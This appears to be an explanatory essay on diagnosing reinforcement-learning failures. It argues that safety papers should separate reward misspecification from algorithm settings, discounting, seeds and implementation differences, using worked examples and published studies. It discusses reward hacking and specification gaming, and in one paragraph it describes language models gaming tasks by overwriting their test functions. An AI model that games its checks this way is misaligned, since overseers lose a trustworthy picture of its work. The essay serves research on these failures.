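# What reinforcement-learning safety papers should report before blaming the reward

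## What it means to blame the reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models.

Such agents sometimes do things that nobody wanted, and the usual explanation is that the designers rewarded the wrong thing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour and attributes many of them to a gap between what the designers intended and what they rewarded. That explanation is often correct, but the behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm, which has many settings of its own, and those settings can produce the same failure even when the reward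 is sound. A safety paper that blames the reward should therefore give some evidence that the algorithm was not the cause.

### Policies, returns and advantages

Dharna and colleagues explain reinforcement learning with a home robot that learns to put a mug in the sink. The numbers added here are invented. Suppose the robot stands in the hall holding the mug. Carrying it to the sink takes ten steps and gives a reward of 10 on the last step. Setting it down on the hall table takes one step and gives a reward of 4, because the designers preferred a mug on the table to a mug on the floor. Dropping it gives no reward. Any of these ends the episode, which is one attempt at the task. These rewards make up the *written reward*, the reward function as a paper would state it. The *intended behaviour* is carrying the mug to the sink.

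A *policy* is the rule that picks the agent's actions. In modern systems, a neural network usually gives a probability for each action. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms instead maximise a discounted return, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps after the first by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the sink is worth 10 and the table 4. With γ = 0.9, the sink is worth 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.87, and the table still 4.

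The *critic* is a learned function that predicts the future return from a state. The algorithm can estimate the value of an action before the episode ends by adding the critic's prediction for a later state to the rewards collected so far, which is called *bootstrapping*.

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a large return alone is not enough, because the action must also do better than the policy typically does from that state. If the robot heads for the sink and the table equally often, its average undiscounted return is 7, so the sink has an advantage of +3 and the table −3. A *policy-gradient* algorithm runs some episodes, estimates these advantages, and makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Here it would teach the robot to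 walk to the sink. With γ = 0.9, the average return is about 3.94, and the table has an advantage of roughly +0.06 and the sink −0.06, so the same algorithm would teach the robot to use the table.

Two policy-gradient algorithms appear often in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) ranks among the most widely used, trains a critic alongside the policy and uses the critic to estimate advantages. Because the policy changes while it learns from a batch of old episodes, PPO multiplies each advantage by an *importance weight*, which is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO clips this ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy.

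Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average, instead of using a critic. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with γ = 1 and PPO commonly with γ below 1, so two laboratories can use the same written reward but maximise different objectives.

### From the written reward to the behaviour

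The algorithm maximises the *training objective*, which is the written reward after discounting, episode limits, clipping, normalisation and penalties have acted on it. This objective can differ from the written reward before any learning happens. Many implementations clip rewards in preprocessing. If the code caps every reward at 1, the sink and the table both give 1, and any discounting makes the table the better choice because its reward comes sooner. Preprocessing can also change what the agent observes. If it crops the sink out of the camera image, the robot has to find the sink without seeing it. An episode limit of eight steps cuts off every walk to the sink, so the best return the robot can collect is 4.

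The advantage estimate can also cause problems. A critic trained only on episodes in which no mug reached the sink may predict 0 for the whole corridor, and a bootstrapped estimate then gives no credit for a step toward the sink. Because the critic learns partly from its own predictions, the mistake can spread. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists errors that "bootstrap into future errors" among the reasons neural networks make the method unstable. GRPO has no critic, but its original form divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in the group. A widely used variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division to avoid a biased gradient, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

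The update rule alone can also spoil a run. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training language models, Verma (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model learning to repair software. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps, and its answers became identical. Verma blames the clipping rule, which capped how much probability a good token could gain. However, the fix both changed the clipping and added a penalty for drifting from the original model, so it does not isolate the cause.

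An agent explores by sampling actions it does not yet favour. An untrained robot might drop the mug on nine of every ten walks to the sink. Heading for the sink then yields an average return of 1, compared with 4 for the table, even with no discounting and perfect advantage estimates. The robot settles on the table and never practises the walk enough to get good at it.

Evaluation comes last, and it can create an apparent result or hide a real one. Verma reports a model that gained 16.7 percentage points on the AIME mathematics competition when it always chose its most likely next token, but got worse when it reasoned at length before answering.

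In most of these cases the robot leaves the mug on the table, although the written reward gives 10 for the sink and only 4 for the table. This behaviour is an *algorithmic artifact*, meaning that the learning algorithm or its settings produced it although the written reward does not favour it. Someone who watched only the robot could not distinguish it from a robot whose designers had mistakenly set the reward for the table to 12.

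### Three claims inside one diagnosis

In a paper, "the reward was misspecified" may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the reward ranks the failure above the intended behaviour, that a different reward would have prevented the failure, or that any competent optimiser of this reward would have produced the failure.

**The ranking claim** is *reward misspecification* in the strict sense. To support it, authors name a concrete intended behaviour and compare its return under the training reward with that of the observed failure, which requires no retraining. For the robot, the intended behaviour has an undiscounted return of 10 and the failure has 4, so the claim fails. It would hold if the table had given a reward of 12. The comparison can overturn a confident diagnosis, as it did for Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, who had at first mistaken a gridworld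 agent's poor exploration for reward hacking.

High reward for a failed attempt is a reason to suspect the reward function, but not enough to blame it, because completing the task might have earned even more. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reported such failures with reward functions that two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, wrote for 20 robotic manipulation tasks. It classed 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions and 4.7% of URDP's as specification gaming, meaning that agents reached high reward while failing the task.

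Testing **the repair claim** requires retraining with the new reward, holding the rest of the setup fixed, and repeating with several random seeds. A successful repair does not prove that the old reward ranked the wrong behaviour first, though authors often take it as proof. For example, the robot that drops nine mugs in ten learns to walk to the sink when the table's reward is cut from 4 to 0, even though the old reward already ranked the sink first. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains why this can happen in general: countless reward functions share the same optimal behaviour, and the choice among them strongly affects how fast an agent learns it. *Causal Reward World Models* found that 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's gave no useful learning signal, so both reward and success stayed near zero. A better reward would help in those cases too, but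 the improvement would not show that the old reward ranked a failure first.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the reward for using the table is 12, the designers correct it to 4, and the robot still drops nine mugs in ten and keeps using the table. The original reward was misspecified, even though correcting it didn't visibly change the robot's behavior.

**The any-optimiser claim** is the strongest of them. In a small environment, authors can solve for the best policies exactly and check that all of them fail. In a large one, they need to run several algorithms and settings, each with several seeds, and check that the failure persists or grows as the return rises. Showing that the reward ranks the failure above the intended behaviour is not enough, because the reward may rank some other behaviour above both, and a better optimiser would then find that one instead.

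*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the claims. It defines reward hacking as the existence of a state and action for which the proxy reward greatly exceeds the true reward, then says that an agent "may converge" to the policy that maximises the proxy and does poorly on the true reward. But adding 100 to the proxy at every step would satisfy the definition, and in episodes of fixed length it would not change how the proxy ranks policies. Showing that a local overestimate leads to a bad optimal policy therefore requires a separate argument.

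### What "hackable" means

The standard formal treatment is narrower than its popular use. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), take two reward functions, typically the proxy used in training and the true reward that captures what the designers want. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

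J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ improves one reward and worsens the other. Their example is a robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward.

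Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean a search that tends to move toward policies with higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches an optimum. They chose this meaning because deep reinforcement learning often ends with a suboptimal policy. Their definition therefore does not support the claim that any competent optimiser would have produced a given failure.

Knowing that a reward is hackable gives little help in diagnosing a particular failure. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they order all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. Almost any practical reward is hackable in this sense, including rewards used to train agents that work well. To diagnose a failure, readers need to know whether the proxy ranks the observed failure above the intended behaviour.

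The discount factor is also part of the environment in this definition. Suppose the mug robot's true reward is 1 for a mug in the sink and 0 otherwise, and the robot has only two policies, always the sink or always the table. At γ = 1 the written reward and the true reward agree. At γ = 0.9 the written reward's discounted return is higher for the table, so the pair becomes hackable although the reward values are unchanged. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "hackable" alone whether to blame the reward or the discount.

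### Failures that appear only after training

Some agents behave well throughout training and fail later. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the training reward was correct, but the agent learned a rule that only happened to fit the task during training. If every training house has its sink on the left, the robot may learn to turn left, and it will then carry the mug to the wrong room in a house with the sink on the right. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* separates failures caused mainly by incorrect training rewards from those caused mainly by inductive biases, the tendencies that govern how a policy generalises to new situations.

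The reward can also be at fault in new situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers write a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, and that optimising the same reward in a new setting, such as a new type of terrain, may lead to behaviour they never wanted. When the reward is a program, authors can run it on the new situation and see which behaviour it favours. If it still favours the intended one, misgeneralisation becomes the better explanation. When human judges supplied the reward, nobody can be sure what reward they would have given in situations that never came up.

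With language models, the term "reward hacking" also causes confusion because it has come to cover any cheating on a task. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates *misspecified-reward exploitation*, in which training reinforces an unwanted strategy that scores highly, from *task gaming*, in which a model cheats on a task that a user has described to it. A model that overwrites its test functions is gaming the task, but this doesn't show that the reward it was trained on was at fault. The essay points to cases where task gaming arose from training on documents about reward hacking, or under training with perfect outcome labels. Blaming the reward therefore requires examining the training process.

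### Where the repair goes

A wrong diagnosis leads designers to fix the wrong thing. Suppose the mug robot prefers the table because its discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the designers respond by cutting the table's reward from 4 to 3.5. The sink is worth 3.87 after discounting, so the robot now chooses the sink. But in a larger house with the sink fourteen steps away, the sink is worth only 10 × 0.9¹³, about 2.54, and the robot prefers the table again. The designers would probably conclude that rewards are hard to write, even though the discount factor caused both failures.

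The opposite error, blaming the optimiser when the reward is at fault, is more dangerous. Longer training or better exploration should reduce a failure caused by poor optimisation, but should worsen one that the reward really does rank highest. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A team that responds to a misspecified reward with a stronger optimiser risks the same collapse.

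Verma disagrees that researchers blame the reward too quickly. He holds that the optimiser is rarely the problem and that the reward is the most under-suspected cause of a disappointing run. He would check the data, reward, evaluation, software framework, infrastructure and configuration before questioning the algorithm. His evidence is one practitioner's experience with language models on a small number of processors. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the algorithm. Verma's non-algorithm causes include a wrong clipping range, a penalty placed in the loss instead of the reward, and a default method of averaging the loss that is biased toward certain lengths. These are all settings of the learning algorithm, so the failures they cause are algorithmic artifacts.

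Verma's test for a bad reward is whether training reward rises while the task metric falls. That pattern is good evidence that the reward ranks the later policy above the earlier one, but it does not show where the intended behaviour would rank. That takes a separate calculation, which readers can rarely do themselves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on learned driving and found only one that thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. The specifications of the other nine came from correspondence with their authors. All eight groups that explained how they arrived at their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. A reward tuned this way may already be compensating for the algorithm it was tuned on.

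## How code, settings and random seeds change what an agent learns

People who tune a reward by trial and error, as the driving researchers did, assume that a better result came from a better reward. Since 2017, several groups have varied other parts of the training, often ones that papers leave out, and the results have changed a lot.

### The same algorithm in two groups of five

The *seed* of a training run is the number that fixes its randomness, such as the network's starting weights and the actions the agent samples. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a benchmark in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. All ten used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, with identical settings but different seeds. The researchers then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged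 each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A statistical test gave p = 0.0016, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, even though the groups differed only in their seeds.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split with a large gap does not show how often such gaps occur. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated this frequency by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 HalfCheetah runs of a single algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and counting how often a test found a significant difference. With five runs per group, the false-positive rate was slightly above the intended 5% for Welch's t-test and about 10% for a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs.

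These rates are less alarming than the single split suggests, at least when researchers run the right test and report every run. Henderson and colleagues found that some papers averaged only their best few runs, and no test corrects for that.

Using only a few seeds can also hide a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five seeds each, the test gave p = 0.1, and they calculated that a comparison of that size had a 51% chance of missing the gap they had observed. With ten seeds each, the difference was clear (p = 0.0037). If researchers retrain with a new reward on a few seeds and the failure becomes rarer, the new seeds may be responsible, and the new reward may have helped even if nothing seems to change.

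### Details that papers leave out

Henderson and colleagues also compared different implementations of the same algorithm, keeping most other factors constant. With the same network size, five runs and two million training steps, TRPO's average return on HalfCheetah was 1,939 in one codebase, 834 in a second and 205 in a third. But the third codebase had the highest return of the three on Hopper, where a one-legged body learns to hop.

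A single setting could matter as much. When they enlarged PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300, keeping the reward the same, its average return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. They found that updates to the larger network changed the policy about 33 times as much, by a standard measure of the distance between policies, and suggested that the clipping range or learning rate would need adjusting to compensate.

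In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared OpenAI's standard PPO implementation with the paper that introduced the algorithm and found nine *code-level optimisations* that that paper barely described or left out. Two change the reward, which the code divides by a running measure of how much returns vary and then clips to a fixed range. Two more do much the same to the agent's observations. A fifth limits how far the critic's predictions can move in an update. The other four are a special scheme for the starting weights, a particular activation function, a learning rate that shrinks over time, and a cap on the size of each gradient.

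Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to fully test only four of PPO's implementation details: reward scaling, critic clipping, the starting weights and the shrinking learning rate. They tried all 16 on-off combinations on two simulated walking tasks, Humanoid and Walker2d. For each combination, they trained agents with five seeds at several learning rates and kept the best rate. Reward scaling, the starting weights and the shrinking learning rate each had a significant effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest returns.

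They then asked how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from the algorithm itself. They trained each algorithm with and without the optimisations, using at least 80 agents for every estimate, and obtained these average returns:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the optimisations | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the optimisations | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
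| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Walker2d, adding the optimisations raised the return by up to 557, while switching between PPO and TRPO changed it by at most 242. The optimisations also had a larger maximum effect than the choice of algorithm on the other two tasks. Without the optimisations, PPO did slightly worse than TRPO on Walker2d.

Engstrom and colleagues go further and say that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the optimisations are held fixed. Their figures don't fully support this. On Humanoid, TRPO scored 224 higher than PPO when both used the optimisations, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The safer conclusion is that the algorithm mattered, but less than the optimisations did.

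The clipped importance weight, usually considered PPO's central idea, also mattered less than its reputation suggests. A version without clipping but with the other optimisations tuned beat plain PPO on all three tasks, although it scored 425 lower than the standard version on Walker2d. A paper that reports only "PPO with a clipping range of 0.2" may therefore omit the details that mattered most.

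The optimisations also affected how the policy changed during training. On Humanoid, the distance between successive policies kept growing under plain PPO, but under the standard version it peaked halfway through and then shrank. Two agents' policies can therefore change differently during training even when the named algorithm and the written reward are the same.

### Five implementations of PPO

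Researchers often treat implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, identified 23 papers that did so and then tested the assumption. They trained PPO agents on 56 Atari games with five implementations: OpenAI's original Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They used the same hyperparameters for each implementation and ran it five times per game, for a total of 1,400 runs. Half of the runs with the first three implementations scored higher than a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou.

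The last two look equally bad in that summary, but their scores on individual games show different patterns. These are average scores over five runs, with Stable Baselines3 for comparison:

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | RLlib | Tianshou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −19.9 | 20.8 |
| Freeway | 33.1 | 12.8 | 33.0 |
| Enduro | 881.9 | 0.0 | 939.6 |
| BattleZone | 23,426 | 3,486 | 3.9 |
| StarGunner | 38,492 | 1,091 | 20.6 |
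| Atlantis | 881,192 | 29,882 | 632 |

RLlib's agents did poorly on all six. Tianshou's matched or beat Stable Baselines3's on the first three and scored almost nothing on the others. Hundal and colleagues attribute successes such as Pong to low maximum scores that agents reach easily. Tianshou's figures look like totals of rewards altered for training, recorded in place of the game scores, which would also explain the results. Atari training code commonly replaces each reward with −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. This makes no difference in Pong, Freeway and Enduro, which award points one at a time, but greatly shrinks the total in games that award hundreds or thousands at once.

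This is an inference from the numbers. Hundal and colleagues report only that Tianshou's developers traced the gap to a misleading code example. If the inference is right, many of those agents may have played well, and Tianshou's low share of superhuman runs reflects a logging choice. RLlib's poor results remain unexplained, and Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in their own configuration could have affected those results.

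The three stronger implementations were about equally good overall, but their average scores differed significantly in nine games. Some of those differences may be chance, since 56 tests at the 5% level should produce about three false alarms. Colas and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold for repeated tests, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. The differences in four of the nine games would still be significant under that correction: Atlantis, ChopperCommand, DoubleDunk and Krull.

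To find the causes, Hundal and colleagues read the code, removed one difference at a time and retrained. Two differences in how the implementations handled gradients had no noticeable effect. The third was a default limit on episode length. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped every game at 108,000 frames, while Baselines allowed more. Giving Baselines the same limit removed the significant differences in Atlantis, DoubleDunk and Tennis. The average score for Baselines fell from 2,088,141 to 848,218 on Atlantis and rose from −14.2 to −3.9 on Tennis.

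The scores came from the last 100 training episodes, so the limit affected both how the agents trained and how long the scored games lasted. The study does not separate these effects, and the policies may have differed less than the scores. For the other six games, developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL suggested two further causes, the treatment of timeouts and the clipping of the critic's predictions, but the study tested neither.

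Hundal and colleagues also tested whether changing the implementation could alter a published conclusion. An earlier study by Islam and colleagues had recommended settings for DDPG on HalfCheetah. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of its comparisons with the DDPG code in Stable Baselines3 and confirmed the best batch size but not the other two recommendations. The recommended network tied with a smaller one, and leaving the rewards unscaled was no better than scaling them. They describe these outcomes as flipped, which is too strong a word for a tie. With five runs per setting on a single task, the comparison could also have missed a real difference.

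### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

The effects of reward design and algorithm choice can be hard to separate even when the code works as expected. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested whether a reward that works with one learning setup also works with another. They used a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

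The largest experiment used 5,196 of these reward functions with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for every action in every state. For each discount factor and learning rate, Booth and colleagues trained ten agents per reward function and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 barely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation). Agents trained with one reward function stayed fed for an average of about 47 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 at 0.99.

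These correlations may arise because a new discount factor changes how fast an agent learns, or because it changes which behaviour earns the highest discounted return, as it did for the mug robot. Booth and colleagues excluded reward functions that obviously favoured drinking over eating, but the remaining ones may still have favoured the wrong behaviour at some discount factors.

A second experiment compared four algorithms, using 107 reward functions that experts had written by hand. All of these functions favoured the right behaviour at least when food and water were close together. The rank correlations across the algorithms ran from −0.08 to 0.25. Under one reward function, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over the course of training, out of a possible million, while agents trained with the A2C algorithm averaged 107 such steps. The gap was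 again statistically significant in 30 further runs of each. The DDQN agents had learned to eat regularly but the A2C agents hardly ever ate, so an observer who saw only the A2C agents could easily have blamed the reward.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts often write bad rewards. They gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for this gridworld. They computed an approximately optimal policy for each participant's reward and discount factor. For 16 of the 30, that policy did worse than the intended one in at least one arrangement of food and water. One participant's reward made it best to stay at the water and drink forever. Because the calculation used each participant's own discount factor, some of the 16 failures might disappear with a different one, but the result is still a reason not to assume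 that the reward is correct.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards to an algorithm or its settings. They counted a participant if a reward the person had tried and abandoned clearly beat the final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. They did not check whether the final choice was better in the participant's own setup, so some of the 15 may just have picked a worse reward.

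Overfitted rewards can also bias later experiments meant to isolate the algorithm's contribution. If researchers tune a reward for the full algorithm and then remove one part, performance may drop only because the reward no longer suits what is left.

### What return leaves out

Most of these studies measure agents' returns, which reveal little about how the agents fail. A HalfCheetah agent with a return of 205 might run slowly, fall over, or move in a way nobody anticipated. The Henderson, Engstrom, Hundal and Colas studies did not sort agents by kind of failure. Booth and colleagues come closer because they measured success at the task instead of the training reward, but they did so in only one gridworld. None of the five studies trained a language model.

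These results therefore mean that a failure reported in a safety paper could come from the algorithm or its settings rather than the reward, but they don't show that this happened in any particular paper. Showing that would require evidence that the specific failure, and not only the return, depends on the algorithm or its settings while the reward stays the same.

The reward might be at fault even when a failure appears with only some random seeds. Suppose a game contains an exploit that earns more reward than playing properly, and the agent discovers it with only two of ten seeds. The written reward is the same in all ten runs, so the exploit would earn more than proper play in any of them.

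## Scoring the intended behaviour under the training reward

Authors can therefore test the ranking claim, that the reward ranks the failure above the intended behaviour, without knowing how the agent learned. They need to compare the *intended-behaviour score*, which is the return of the intended behaviour under the training reward, with the failure's return under the same reward.

Researchers more often judge a reward by training an agent on it and watching the result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and explain how it can mislead. A good reward looks bad when the algorithm fails to optimise it, and a bad reward can look good. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent goes to A, and nobody notices the mistake until A becomes unreachable and the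 agent goes to C instead of B.

### How to compute the score

1. Describe a concrete intended behaviour, either as a policy or as a set of trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.
2. Run it in the training environment, from the same starting states as the failed agent and with the same rules for ending an episode.
3. Score both behaviours with the reward code that trained the agent, including every bonus and penalty.
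4. Report both returns without discounting and with the discount factor used in training.
5. Give the number of episodes and training runs behind each return, and a measure of its uncertainty.

If the intended behaviour earns a higher return than the learned behaviour without discounting but a lower one with it, authors should suspect the discount factor before the reward. If the training code clips rewards, they should also report both returns after clipping.

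The starting states matter because of *shaping rewards*, bonuses that guide an agent while it learns. The standard safe kind adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is a number that the designers assign to each state. Over an endless episode these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the first state. If two behaviours start in the same state, their total rewards change by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that such shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order only if both behaviours have the same distribution of starting states.

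In a deterministic environment, a fixed policy that makes no random choices always earns the same return, so one episode is enough to measure it. Otherwise, authors can run both behaviours from the same set of random starts and report the average difference in return with a confidence interval. If only two of ten training seeds produced the failure, authors should measure its return on those two agents, because an average over all ten would describe neither behaviour.

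### Where to get the intended behaviour

In small environments, authors can plan exactly, usually by value iteration. This method assigns a value to every state and repeatedly replaces it with the highest available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Once the values stop changing, they give the best possible return from each state. The behaviour that scores highest under a faulty reward may be the failure itself, so authors should forbid the failure when planning and then score the resulting path under the training reward.

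A **scripted policy** is a controller that someone writes by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of systems in which language models write reward functions, used scripted experts to screen rewards for a robot arm. Before training, the software checked that each candidate reward function gave the expert a higher reward than a policy that acted at random. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates. A random policy is easy to outscore, and comparing the expert with the observed failure would be a harder test. CARD, one of the systems in the comparison, uses a stricter check, which tests whether a new reward ranks successful trajectories stored from earlier rounds above failed ones.

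**Human demonstrations** suit games and robots that people can control. Researchers should record the demonstrator's actions and replay them in the environment, because the reward often depends on quantities that a video does not show, such as contact force.

Authors can get an agent that does the task by training on a repaired reward, then score that agent under the original reward. If they have already tested the repair and it worked, they have such an agent, and scoring it takes only a few more episodes.

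**Reference answers** serve the same purpose for language models. Authors take prompts on which the model misbehaved, find or write correct answers, and score them with the same grader, including any penalties for length or format. The answers must follow the format the prompt asked for. Otherwise the grader may reject a correct answer over a missing tag, and the authors would wrongly conclude that the reward penalises correctness.

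### A gridworld with a rewarding pit

Jueng built a teaching tool around a world of 25 cells. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode. Two pits, each four steps from the start, also end the episode and normally give −10. Every other step gives −0.1. The discount factor is 0.95.

The shortest path to the goal has seven ordinary steps followed by the one that reaches it, so its discounted return is

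10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38.

For a pit with reward R, the return is

R × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.857R − 0.285.

The two are equal when R is about 7.774, which matches the threshold Jueng found by numerical search. The table gives the returns for the three pit rewards at which Jueng ran agents (−10, +5 and +20), plus an added calculation for +9.

| Pit reward | Pit, discounted | Goal, discounted | Pit, undiscounted | Goal, undiscounted | What Q-learning agents did |
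|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | −10.3 | 9.3 | Reached the goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | 4.7 | 9.3 | Ended in a pit, 10 of 10 seeds |
| +9 | 7.43 | 6.38 | 8.7 | 9.3 | Not run |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | 19.7 | 9.3 | Ended in a pit, 10 of 10 seeds |

The agents at +5 and +20 look the same to an observer, and Jueng first misread the +5 case as reward hacking. Comparing the returns for the pit and the goal distinguishes the two cases. At +20, the pit has the higher return with or without discounting. At +5, the goal has the higher return both ways, so neither the written reward nor the discount factor favours the pit. At +9, the goal has a slightly higher return without discounting, and only the discount puts the pit ahead.

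Jueng attributes the +5 failure to poor exploration, because the pits are closer and falling into one ends the episode before the agent can find the goal. The training record supports this explanation. Jueng reports that 100% of training episodes ended in a pit, so the agents can rarely, if ever, have received the goal's reward. A coding error is unlikely, because the same learning rule picked an optimal action in 98.5% of states in a separate test at the original rewards. But Jueng did not rerun the +5 case with more exploration, so the amount needed is unknown.

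### Testing the verdict

Restoring the pit to −10 also removes the +5 failure. With the original rewards, agents learned the path to the goal whether they acted at random 5%, 30% or 100% of the time. This result is good evidence for the repair claim, although the reward already ranked the goal first before the repair.

The repair works because it makes falling into the pit worse than wandering. An agent that paced back and forth forever would receive −0.1 at every step, for a discounted return of −0.1 / (1 − 0.95), or −2. When the pit's reward is +5, falling in has a discounted return of 4.00, so an agent that has not yet found the goal gains by doing it. When the pit's reward is −10, the return from falling in drops to −8.86, which is worse than pacing forever.

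This comparison also shows that the +5 case is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, if the original reward represents what the designers want. Moving from pacing to the pit raises the return under the edited reward from −2 to 4.00 and lowers it under the original reward from −2 to −8.86. Skalse and colleagues add that known examples of reward hacking are not always optimal under the proxy. A student who calls the +5 case reward hacking is therefore using the term in an accepted sense.

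*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different definition, which compares the proxy's best policy with a reference policy, such as typical human driving. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy but its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy is the eight-step walk to the goal, on which the original and edited rewards are identical. At +5, the best policy also reaches the goal, so the reward is not hackable. At +20, the best policy earns −8.86 under the original reward, compared with 6.38 for the reference policy, so the reward is hackable. Authors who use the term should say which definition they mean, but they can report the two returns without deciding which definition is right.

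The score settles the ranking claim for the two behaviours compared and leaves the repair claim open.

The any-optimiser claim is false if the intended behaviour has a higher return than the failure under the training objective, because a perfect optimiser would earn at least that much and so would not choose the failure. If the failure has the higher return, authors still have to rule out a third behaviour that beats both. In the +20 gridworld, value iteration rules this out by covering every possible policy.

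### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Authors can score behaviours without training anything, as Knox and colleagues did in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. With help from the publications' authors, they could estimate both returns for nine of the ten publications they examined closely. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher return than the parked car.

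Neither car does what the designers want, so the test does not show whether the reward ranks safe driving first. A car trained on one of these seven rewards might crash because crashing earns more than a safe trip, or because the algorithm never learned to complete a safe trip, which would have earned more. Similarly, the reward in the +5 gridworld wrongly ranks the pit above pacing but still ranks the goal first.

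Knox and colleagues then brought in the successful trip. They calculated the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

If a successful trip is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, then p is 5/6, so driving scores higher than parking as long as the car completes more than five trips for every crash. The researchers roughly estimate that none of the nine published rewards required driving more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that teenager before parking scored higher. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

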